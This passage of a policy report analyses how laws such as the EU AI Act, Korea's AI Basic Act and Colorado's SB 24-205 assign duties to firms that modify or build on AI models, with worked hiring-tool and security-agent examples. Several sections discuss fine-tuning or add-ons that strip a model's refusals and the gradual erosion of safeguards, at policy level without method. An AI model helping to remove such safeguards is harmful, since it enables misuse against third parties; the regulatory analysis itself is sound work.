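This test would cover the security company through the third question. It would miss the hiring firm if fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals without anyone noticing, but would cover it if the firm had tested the model and found the damage. Firms would therefore have a reason not to test. A law could hold firms to what a competent developer should have known, or require a short test of refusals after any fine-tuning of a regulated model.

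### What duties would cost

Registration is the lightest duty that Williams and colleagues list. Developers might also have to update the provider's documentation, test the modified model, add safeguards, report incidents to the provider or the authorities, and adopt internal policies. Some of these could be derived duties, which a developer meets by staying within the limits of the provider's safety case.

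Much of the cost of complying with such rules is the same for a small firm as for a large one. If compliance cost €100,000 a year, a firm with €1 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, and a firm with €1 billion would spend 0.01%. Some small firms would leave the market or never enter it, which would help their larger competitors. Others might ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect to be caught.

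The regulator has a similar problem. Suppose it has 20 experts who can each review ten safety cases a year. They could examine every case and return to the difficult ones if the law covers 50 firms, but with 5,000 firms, each could expect a review only once every 25 years. Williams and colleagues also warn that there may be too few qualified people to write so many safety cases, so their quality could fall.

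Registration and basic documentation would cost much less, and regulators would learn who is modifying models and how. But a register doesn't itself protect anyone. If the only safety duty on application developers were weaker than what they already did, providers might do less about safety, as in the game that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied.

### EU rules for high-risk products

The EU's AI Act already binds some application developers, because its term "provider" covers the makers of finished AI systems as well as the makers of models. A firm that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name is that system's provider, even if another company trained the underlying model.

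The hiring firm is therefore a provider under EU law, and would be even if it had never fine-tuned anything. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the uses the Act treats as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will have to manage risks throughout the tool's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make sure people can oversee the tool. Before selling the tool, the firm will also have to assess whether it complies, and for hiring tools the firm can do this assessment itself.

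A firm that took over someone else's system can also become its provider. Article 25(1), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page gives in its amended form, lists three ways this can happen:

- The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that sold the hiring tool under its own brand would become a provider, though it could agree by contract that the hiring firm would do the work.
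- The firm substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. The Act calls a change substantial if the original compliance assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An employer that retrained the hiring tool on its own past decisions might make such a change.
- The firm changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer could do this by setting up a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

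After any of these events, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of an office assistant therefore benefits from banning its use in hiring, even if it doesn't intend to enforce the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic currently allow hiring uses under certain conditions, so they probably couldn't rely on this exception.

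The boundaries of these events are unclear. A recruiter who pastes twenty CVs into a general chatbot one afternoon may have changed the chatbot's purpose or just used it badly. If the employer becomes a provider as a result, it needs a compliance assessment for a product it can't inspect. Otherwise, the high-risk duties on providers might apply to nobody.

Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (*Article 96*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both as forthcoming. The AI Office was still working on them in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

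The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include testing networks for weaknesses, so neither the ordinary duties of a high-risk provider nor Article 25 applies to the security company's agent.

### EU rules for modified models

A firm that changes a general-purpose model can also become a model provider. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, so the Commission issued guidelines in 2025 to clarify this. They indicate how the Commission will apply the Act, but they are not binding law.

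According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, anyone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

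The hiring firm is nowhere near either limit. Suppose its model has 100 billion parameters, and the firm trains it three times over on 5,000 applications of 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. That makes 30 million tokens in all. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning takes:

6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^7 = 1.8 × 10^19 operations.

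The firm would have to do about 1,850 times as much training to reach even the lower fallback threshold. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, so few firms will come near a third.

The fallback can also be far stricter than the main rule. If a provider trained its model with 5 × 10^26 operations, the main rule sets the limit at a third of that, or about 1.7 × 10^26. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure faces a limit fifty times lower. Large modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the provider for the figure, and a provider that refuses gains some power over them.

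CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification. For example, it might add details of its new training data to the existing documentation. A company that builds a model into a customer chatbot without materially changing the model stays outside these rules, however many customers use the chatbot.

Computing power is easy to count, but it measures the effort a firm put into a change rather than its effect. The Commission's broader test, a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk, could in principle cover a dangerous modification that used little computing power. A regulator would then have to prove that the capabilities or risk had changed significantly, without relying on the threshold.

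### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed most of the duties that follow from the three events in Article 25(1), but did not change the events themselves.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
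| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027, delayed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on national authorities that weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, supports the first explanation. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the required standards, on quality management. A small firm would have struggled to comply without the missing standards, since following a recognised standard is the easiest way to show compliance.

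The Omnibus also keeps a concession for older products. If the hiring firm first sells its tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to that tool until its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The concession gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes. Replacing an old foundation model with a safer one might count as a significant change, so developers might put off an update that regulators would want.

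Small firms can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized firms set up a simpler quality management system, an option previously open only to the very smallest. The maximum fine for these firms is the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the two limits are €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so a firm with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €30,000. The Omnibus extended the use of the lower limit to somewhat larger companies. It also introduced fines for breaching the duty to help a new provider or the duty to supply information under Article 25(4).

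Supervision will often be divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own model. When another firm builds the system, a national authority normally supervises it. If the hiring tool discriminated because of a fault in the underlying model, a national authority would be responsible for the tool and the AI Office for the model.

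The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the changes weaken the Act and encourage companies to lobby for further changes. The criticism has some merit, because job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection, though they can still rely on employment and data protection law in the meantime.

### The ban on AI-made intimate images

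The newest EU rules on AI systems took effect on 2 December 2026. They ban systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. EDRi accepts that the harms are real but objects that legislators rushed the bans through and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibitions.

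The bans apply differently to sellers and users. A firm may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it, unless the firm has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. Examples in the Official Journal of the European Union text include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

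These rules bind application developers regardless of their size or how little they changed the model. A two-person firm that sells a "nudify" app built on someone else's image model breaks the law even if it used no computing power for training. The maker of a general photo editor must consider whether customers could easily misuse it and, if so, add safeguards.

The ban on foreseeable misuse covers only what a system can do "without requiring significant technical modification", a limit that matters for model providers and open-weight models. Suppose an image generator refuses to undress people, but anyone can remove the refusal by downloading a small add-on that someone else has trained. If "significant" refers to the user's effort, the modification is minor and the original seller may be responsible. If it refers to the effect on the system, the modification is major and responsibility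 falls on whoever made or used the add-on. Courts or regulators will have to choose between these readings.

Legislators could use the same approach for some severe risks. They could forbid the sale of an agent that foreseeably breaks into other people's networks unless it has reasonable safeguards, such as a check that the customer controls each address. The security company would know what it had to do, and a regulator wouldn't need to measure how much the company had changed the model. Such a rule would be harder to write for biological weapons, where there is less agreement on which safeguards are good enough.

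### China, South Korea and Colorado

China registers applications and models separately. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before opening to the public. An application that directly calls a model which has completed this process can use a simpler registration with the local internet regulator, but it must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 302 filed services and 105 applications registered through the simpler route. Both numbers are probably much higher now.

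This design lets a small developer rely on the model provider's work, and it shows the public which model each product uses. A firm that retrains an approved model rather than just calling it may need the full filing. But the rules are mostly about content and cover services offered to the public. The hiring tool and the security agent aren't offered to the public, so the rules probably wouldn't cover them. The design also gives the state control over what chatbots can say about politics, but another country could copy the registration system without adopting that control.

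South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use somebody else's AI to offer products or services, and it can impose duties on both. A company that offers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions, must manage risks, explain results where technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. Separate safety duties apply to AI trained with at least 10^26 operations.

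Korea's law would cover the hiring firm because of what its product does, regardless of how much the firm had modified the model. The security company would again escape the main duties, because testing networks is not one of the listed high-impact uses. Penalties are light. Fines reach at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

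Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, a law on high-risk AI, in May 2024. In 2025 the legislature postponed its effective date to mid-2026 while it reconsidered the contents. The 2024 text defines modification by its effect. A firm counts as a developer if it deliberately changes an AI system in a way that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment caused by the system.

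Under that text, developers of systems for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give deployers the information they needed. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, tell people about its use, and offer an appeal against bad decisions. Employers with fewer than 50 workers were excused from some of these duties if they didn't train the system on their own data. A firm could become a developer by writing a new system prompt, if the prompt foreseeably caused discrimination, even though a huge training run might not make it one. This definition is precise, but it leaves firms uncertain because they have to predict the effect of a change before they know whether the law applies.

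### Hard cases

The rules differ in how they treat a change that requires few resources, leaves the parameters unchanged, or is one of many. The table assumes that the original model is already regulated, and it omits the ban on intimate images.

| Case | EU high-risk rules | EU one-third threshold | Colorado's 2024 text | Test proposed by Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fine-tuning that removes a general model's refusals | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the developer knew |
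| Forty rounds of fine-tuning, each using 1% of the original computing power | Not covered | No single round covered | Not covered | Depends on what each developer knew |
| Hiring tool | Covered from December 2027, if first sold after that or significantly redesigned | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if the firm noticed weakened refusals |
| Security agent | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

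Thresholds based on computing power fail most clearly with cheap fine-tuning. A developer can spend a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals and publish the result for anyone to download. A threshold low enough to cover this developer would also cover thousands of firms doing ordinary fine-tuning. A direct ban on knowingly removing safeguards against severe misuse would be easier to justify, with an exception for safety researchers who keep the modified model secure.

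Long chains of small changes are harder to deal with. A developer that fine-tunes a model every month with 1% of the original computing power will have used more than a third of the original amount after 34 months. If regulators look at each update separately, none of them crosses the one-third threshold. If several firms made the updates, perhaps none of the firms knows the total.

Safeguards can wear away in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and each developer that modifies it removes a tenth of the remaining refusals. The first developer's version refuses about 86%, which may look acceptable. The seventh developer's version refuses only about 45%, though each developer saw only a modest fall. Each developer should therefore compare its version with the provider's original rather than with the version it received.

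Aviation regulators have a procedure for this kind of problem. Williams and colleagues explain that in the United States and the EU, a company that wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate. The company must show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just that the new part works. Minor changes receive less scrutiny, and an extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. Similarly, European medicines regulators require manufacturers to notify them of small changes and get approval for major ones.

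The comparison with aviation is weak because an aviation regulator can compare a modified aircraft with the original it already approved, while the EU, California and New York don't approve frontier models before release. A provider's safety case could serve as the starting point if it stated its assumptions clearly.

The simplest way to cover the security agent would be a rule for firms that sell agents able to attack computer systems. The rule could require them to register, verify who owns each target, keep a way to stop the agent, and report attacks that went astray. It would cover few companies, and would not cover the hiring firm. But legislators would have to name the dangerous activities in advance and add to the list as models became more capable.

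## Requirements and information passed up the chain

A law can make an application developer responsible for its product, but the developer often can't comply without help from the model provider. For example, a developer that must show its hiring tool ranks applicants accurately and fairly has to ask the provider how it trained the underlying model.

An upward requirement is a condition or report that travels from the deployer or application developer towards the model provider. It can take three forms:

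- A condition of purchase is a term that a supplier must accept to win or keep a contract. An employer might refuse to buy a hiring tool unless the maker hands over the results of a discrimination test.
- A request for information asks a supplier for facts that the customer can't find out alone, such as how well a model reads CVs in Polish.
- An incident report tells a supplier that something has gone wrong in a product that contains its model.

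Conditions of purchase work only if the supplier wants the customer's business. A request for information can be backed by a legal right to an answer, so even a small customer can make one. Incident reports depend on someone noticing the harm and having a reason to report it.

### How a developer's duty becomes a demand

The EU's rules for high-risk products will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes what suppliers might need to share for each of several of these rules. The table applies the proposals to the hiring firm.

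| The hiring firm's duty | What it may need from a supplier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | The model's intended purpose, known risks, safeguards and the scope of testing | Whether the provider tested the model for bias when it ranks people |
| Check training data | The type of data, checks for quality and bias, and known gaps | Whether the data included few CVs from older workers |
| Achieve suitable accuracy and security | Average performance, how much it varies, and known weaknesses | Whether accuracy falls for CVs in less common languages |
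| Monitor the tool after sale | Changes to the model, newly discovered risks and updates | A warning before the host replaces the model with a newer version |

A developer could test the finished product without information about the model. But Schnurr points out that this information helps the developer find the cause of a fault, and may reveal weaknesses that tests of the whole product miss.

The provider has to announce some of this information, because the hiring firm can't ask about a model change it doesn't know about. But the provider can't guess that a customer is worried about Polish CVs, so the customer has to ask. Schnurr therefore recommends that contracts cover both announcements and requests.

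Developers are already asking their suppliers for clarity, more than a year before the rules apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that suppliers also depend on developers, because some risks appear only when someone combines a model with particular tools in a particular setting.

### What EU law requires suppliers to share

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms that integrate their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. This applies whatever those firms build. The EU's Code of Practice includes a template for the documentation. Schnurr considers the template a natural starting point for high-risk products too, but expects their developers to need more, because the same document has to serve every customer. A firm developing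 hiring software, for example, would learn what kinds of data went into the model but probably not how it treats two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

Article 25(2) applies when a customer turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one. The law firm CMS (2026) gives the example of a recruiting team that uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates. The team's employer might become the provider of a high-risk system, and Microsoft would then have to help it comply. The 2026 Omnibus made this duty more specific, for example by explicitly including access for testing.

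Banning high-risk uses releases the original provider from this duty, but a ban in the terms of service may not exempt it from the high-risk rules altogether. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines, published by the European Commission in May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that promoted its office assistant for recruitment while banning that use in its terms might therefore have all the duties of a high-risk provider, which are much heavier than the duty to help a customer.

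Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, whether or not anyone has changed the system's purpose. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) added "AI model" to the list of supplies that the article covers, which made clear that it includes foundation models.

The article exempts suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, but it doesn't exempt suppliers of general-purpose models. The provider of an open-source model without systemic risk generally owes no documentation under Article 53(1)(b), yet it would need a written agreement with a hiring firm that downloaded the model for a high-risk tool, even though the provider may not know who downloaded it.

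The security company has a much weaker right to information under these provisions because its agent isn't a high-risk product under EU law, even though the agent could do more damage than the other firm's product. The company can ask for the general documentation under Article 53(1)(b), but it has to negotiate for anything else.

### Two ways to arrange the agreements

Article 25(4) is hard to apply when a developer doesn't know all its suppliers. Suppose the hiring tool has five suppliers. The firm rents its model from a host, buys extra training data from a data company, and pays an outside service to turn scanned CVs into text. The host and the text service get their models from two different providers, neither of which the firm has dealt with.

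Schnurr compares two arrangements. In a bilateral arrangement, the developer makes an agreement with every supplier. In a chain-based one, each firm deals only with its direct suppliers, which obtain what they need from their own suppliers and pass it on.

Under the bilateral arrangement, the hiring firm needs five agreements, including two with companies that may not know it exists. Under the chain, it needs three, but the host and the text service each need one with the model provider that supplies them, so the total is still five. The chain reduces the total only when many developers share suppliers. The last two columns of the table assume that 1,000 developers use the same five suppliers in the same way.

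| Arrangement | Agreements the hiring firm makes | Total for one tool | Total for 1,000 developers | Agreements each model provider makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Chain-based | 3 | 5 | 3,002 | 1 |

In the chain-based arrangement, each developer makes three agreements, and the host and the text service make two more in total with their model providers. Those two companies already have contracts with their providers, so they would only have to add terms. The bilateral arrangement would require thousands of new relationships between firms that otherwise have no business with each other.

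Neither arrangement works well for agents that choose their suppliers while running. If a hiring agent searches the web for a candidate's former employer, the search company briefly becomes a supplier and won't know that it has helped rank a job applicant. Schnurr thinks a written agreement is probably impossible in such cases.

The wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral arrangement, since it refers only to the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers, but Schnurr recommends the chain. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's binding text, refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which may mean only those the developer added itself. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the developer for the high-risk system.

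This would be practical, but if the hiring firm rents its model through a host, the model provider, which knows most about the model, would owe the firm nothing under Article 25(4). The host could pass on only what its own contract entitled it to, and a model provider that wanted to avoid questions could sell through hosts. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely does not address exchanges further up the chain and asks regulators for guidance. Legislators have since added AI models to the article by name, which also makes it harder to argue that they meant to leave out model providers whenever a host stands in between. Regulators could use the chain for routine information and let a developer go directly to the model provider when its own supplier can't answer.

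Some companies with an interest in these rules support Schnurr's publisher, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), whose members include companies and regulators. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. Microsoft both hosts and makes AI products, so it would benefit from narrower duties on suppliers. CERRE states that the paper's views are the author's alone.

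A firm can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, so the practical case for the chain doesn't depend on who paid for the paper. Schnurr's proposal to let suppliers rule out high-risk uses by declaration deserves more suspicion, because Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out. Schnurr would deny this opt-out to suppliers that knew about and accepted the high-risk use, for example by marketing their product for it.

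### What a supplier can refuse

Under Article 25(4), a supplier only has to provide information the developer needs to meet its duties under the Act, and the developer's request can't go beyond the generally acknowledged state of the art. The hiring firm could ask whether the provider had tested its model for bias against certain names, but because its duties concern hiring, it couldn't insist on seeing tests of whether the model helps to make biological weapons. So even where the article applies, it gives developers little access to the evidence behind frontier safety commitments.

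Schnurr worries that broad or speculative requests could overwhelm suppliers that have many customers and delay their answers to reasonable requests. As a guide, Schnurr suggests that the more a component affects the product's risks, the more a developer should be able to ask about it. The hiring firm could ask a lot about the model that ranks applicants and less about the service that reads scanned CVs, though that service could still matter if it often misread names with unusual accent marks.

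Suppliers can also invoke trade secrets. Article 25(5), in the consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), protects trade secrets and confidential business information under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention the written agreements in paragraph 4. For those agreements, Schnurr relies on another part of the same recital, which guides interpretation and has less force than the article itself.

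Schnurr proposes sorting information by sensitivity. A supplier would publish general facts, such as a model's purpose and main functions. It would share test results with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive material, such as unfixed security weaknesses or details of training data sources, could go to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer.

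If the model provider refuses to show the hiring firm its internal bias tests, a testing laboratory could examine them in confidence and tell the firm whether the model met an agreed standard. The laboratory could do this once for hundreds of customers, which would cost far less than separate negotiations. Its finding would cover only the original model, so the hiring firm would still have to test its fine-tuned version. The firm would also have to trust a laboratory that the provider may have chosen and paid.

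The parties could arrange this by contract, since the laboratory's assurance would eventually reach the developer. Sending the information to a regulator instead would be a bigger legal step, because Article 25(4) requires suppliers to help the developer. Schnurr thinks official guidance could make sending it to a regulator possible.

### Incident reports between firms

Suppose an employer discovers that its hiring tool has put nearly every applicant over fifty at the bottom of its rankings. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and this could easily be one. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26(5) will require the employer to immediately tell the tool's developer, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the employer can't reach the developer, it will have to follow the incident-reporting rules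 that normally apply to the developer. The employer will also have to stop using the tool and report the problem even if it only suspects that normal use creates a serious enough risk.

The hiring firm must then report the incident to the authorities and investigate it. But these provisions do not require the firm to tell the model provider, and Schnurr notes that the Act creates no separate duty for suppliers to help with the investigation. The provider must help only to the extent that Article 25(4) requires.

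A fault in a model may affect many products. Ten developers might each notice a few strange rankings and dismiss them, but a model provider that heard from all ten could recognise a pattern and warn other developers. Schnurr therefore wants providers and developers to report to each other, and suggests a shared industry database like those in aviation and cybersecurity. Existing AI incident databases rely largely on reports from users.

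Firms may have good reasons not to report incidents. If the security company told its model provider that its agent had broken into a neighbouring business, it would be admitting a breach of the provider's usage policy, and the provider could suspend the company's access. A provider that wants to hear about incidents could promise not to suspend customers who report promptly and fix the problem, but it would have to exclude deliberate misuse.

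The security company also falls outside the EU's reporting rules for high-risk products. Its model provider may have to report serious incidents under the Code of Practice or New York's RAISE Act, but it can't report incidents it doesn't know about. A contract term requiring application developers to tell the provider about attacks that hit unintended targets would add almost no burden and would make the provider's existing duty much more useful.

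### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

The hiring firm is too small to set conditions for a model provider. A large employer could require the firm to supply bias tests, but the firm would have no similar power over its host. Governments are among the few buyers strong enough to change a provider's terms, and they may want fewer safety limits.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, by the appeals court's account, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

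In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such a clause would let the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the provider's usage policy forbids it. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

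Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two legal powers, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Her order blocked the wider measures against Anthropic, including one that told military contractors not to do unrelated business with it. The Department could still stop buying Claude (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Popular AI, 2026).

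On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. The decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Neither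 ruling stops the Department from insisting on "any lawful use" in new contracts.

The Department's clause is reasonable in one respect. Elected governments answer for military decisions, and it is odd for a private company to decide through its policy which lawful operations an army may conduct. But the provider may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable, and the law may not yet address what the model makes possible. A buyer that rejects the provider's limits can choose another supplier, as even Lin's ruling allows.

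The designation also affected application developers. If the security company tested military networks with an agent built on Claude, it would have to change models for that work, although it had no part in the dispute. Other providers now know that if they keep a limit, they could lose sales to customers who do military work as well as their own military contracts. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the contract, but a provider that depended more on military sales might have dropped them.

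### Pledges about model choice

A single application developer may be too small to influence a model provider. A sourcing pledge, a promise to use only models whose providers have made safety commitments, might influence one if a large group of developers made it and would all leave the provider together.

The group would need a standard and someone to apply it. One candidate for the standard is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a guide from the University of California, Berkeley (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). Its minimum expectations of providers include setting limits on unacceptable risk, identifying foreseeable misuse, having testers attack the model, and considering the results before continuing with development or release. The guide is meant mainly for model providers, but Barrett and colleagues expect it to help deployers,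 evaluators and regulators judge how far a provider has followed good practice. The group could pay one assessor to make that judgment on behalf of all its members.

Members would also need to know what happens when a provider weakens its commitments, as several have done. A pledge could give developers six months to switch providers, or let them keep using the current model but not adopt the next one. Customers would need a way to check which model a product uses, because a developer's word may not be enough. FoloToy advertised an OpenAI model for its teddy bear while OpenAI said the company had no access.

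Even if the group solves these problems, the small number of suppliers weakens the pledge. Most makers of widely used agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If all three providers meet the standard, the pledge changes nothing for these developers. If one fails, its customers can switch to either of the other two. If all three fail, developers must break the pledge or use less capable models.

The grades that Stelling and colleagues gave to twelve companies' safety frameworks show how hard it would be to choose a minimum score. A minimum of 8% would have excluded none of the companies, 20% at least half, and 40% all of them. A group could start with a minimum that several providers already meet and announce yearly increases. That would give providers time to improve and developers time to prepare to switch providers.

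A provider will also consider whether the developers would really leave. If they bring in 5% of its profit and meeting the standard would cost it 2%, it gains by complying only if it sees more than a 40% chance of losing them all by refusing. It may reasonably think the chance is lower, because a developer like the hiring firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests on a new model, and switching might bring an older tool under the EU's high-risk rules sooner than planned.

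Hosts could make a stronger pledge by refusing to offer models from providers without adequate commitments. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft did this, they would affect thousands of developers at once. But all three also make their own models, so an outside assessor would have to decide which models to exclude to keep them from judging their competitors.

Government buyers can also make a pledge impossible to keep. Anthropic's framework received the highest of the twelve grades, so a security company that had promised to use only the top-graded provider would have chosen Claude and could then have lost its Pentagon work. The most dangerous developers are also the least likely to join. Someone building a tool for criminals can download an open-weight model and has no reason to care who else refuses to use it.

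## Tracing responsibility when several firms shaped the system

A firm can learn from an incident report that something has gone wrong, but rarely who is responsible. When several firms have shaped a product, people can name different firms and all be right, because they mean different things by "responsible".

### Five meanings of "responsible"

A firm may have caused a harm, been able to prevent it, known of the risk, or had a duty to act, or it may have to pay for the harm. In the hiring example, each of these can be true of a different firm.

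Suppose the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant aged 58. Investigators find that the original model gives lower scores to CVs with early graduation dates, and that the hiring firm's fine-tuning did not change this. The host had heard about the problem from another customer and told nobody.

| Notion | Firm | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm | Model provider | Its training gave the model the tendency |
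| Could have prevented it | Hiring firm | It could have tested pairs of CVs that differed only in their dates, and corrected the scores |
| Knew of the risk | Host | Another customer had complained |
| Had a duty | Employer | Employment law forbids it to discriminate, whatever tool it uses |
| Has to pay | Employer's insurer | The employer had bought cover for such claims |

Real cases are rarely as simple as the table. The employer also helped cause the rejection by following the ranking, and several firms could have prevented it. But the table shows why "the provider's model was biased, so the provider should pay" is an incomplete argument. It leaves out what the provider knew, could have done and was required to do.

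The hiring firm didn't know about the problem because it never looked. If a competent firm would have looked, the hiring firm failed in its duty despite not knowing. Most people seem to agree. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer about equally whether it had ignored worrying test results for profit or had run no tests at all.

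### Many hands

The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when a company usually assembled software from various parts and sold the finished product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has since become harder. Each firm now runs its own component as a service, and data passes between firms whenever someone uses the product, so an investigator who examines only one firm will miss much of what happened.

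Errors by different firms can combine to cause harm. Suppose an applicant deserves 74 points and needs 70 to reach the shortlist. The original model wrongly takes off 3 points and the hiring firm's fine-tuning wrongly takes off another 3, so the applicant gets 68 and misses the shortlist. With only one of these errors, the score would have been 71, so each firm can truthfully say that its own error would have been harmless alone.

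Now suppose each error lowers the score by 5 points. The applicant gets 64, and correcting one error would raise that only to 69, which is still too low. If a firm causes a harm only when the harm would not have happened without its error, neither firm caused the rejection, although together they did.

In real systems, the total error may not be the sum of the errors in each component. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between AI supply chains and a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that spoiled the taste. Sometimes the components are bad only in combination, and an investigator may then be unable to divide the harm into shares, even with full access to every component.

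When several firms shape a system, they can still be responsible for it, but to different degrees. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some firms supply only supporting services. The hiring firm could move its files to another storage company without changing any rankings, so the storage company bears little responsibility.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm can't see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those firms deal with, but it often knows nothing about the rest of the chain.

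The hiring firm can identify its host and the employer, and probably knows whose model it rents, but it doesn't know who labelled the provider's training data. The provider can identify the host but perhaps not the hiring firm, let alone the employer. The rejected applicant can identify only the employer.

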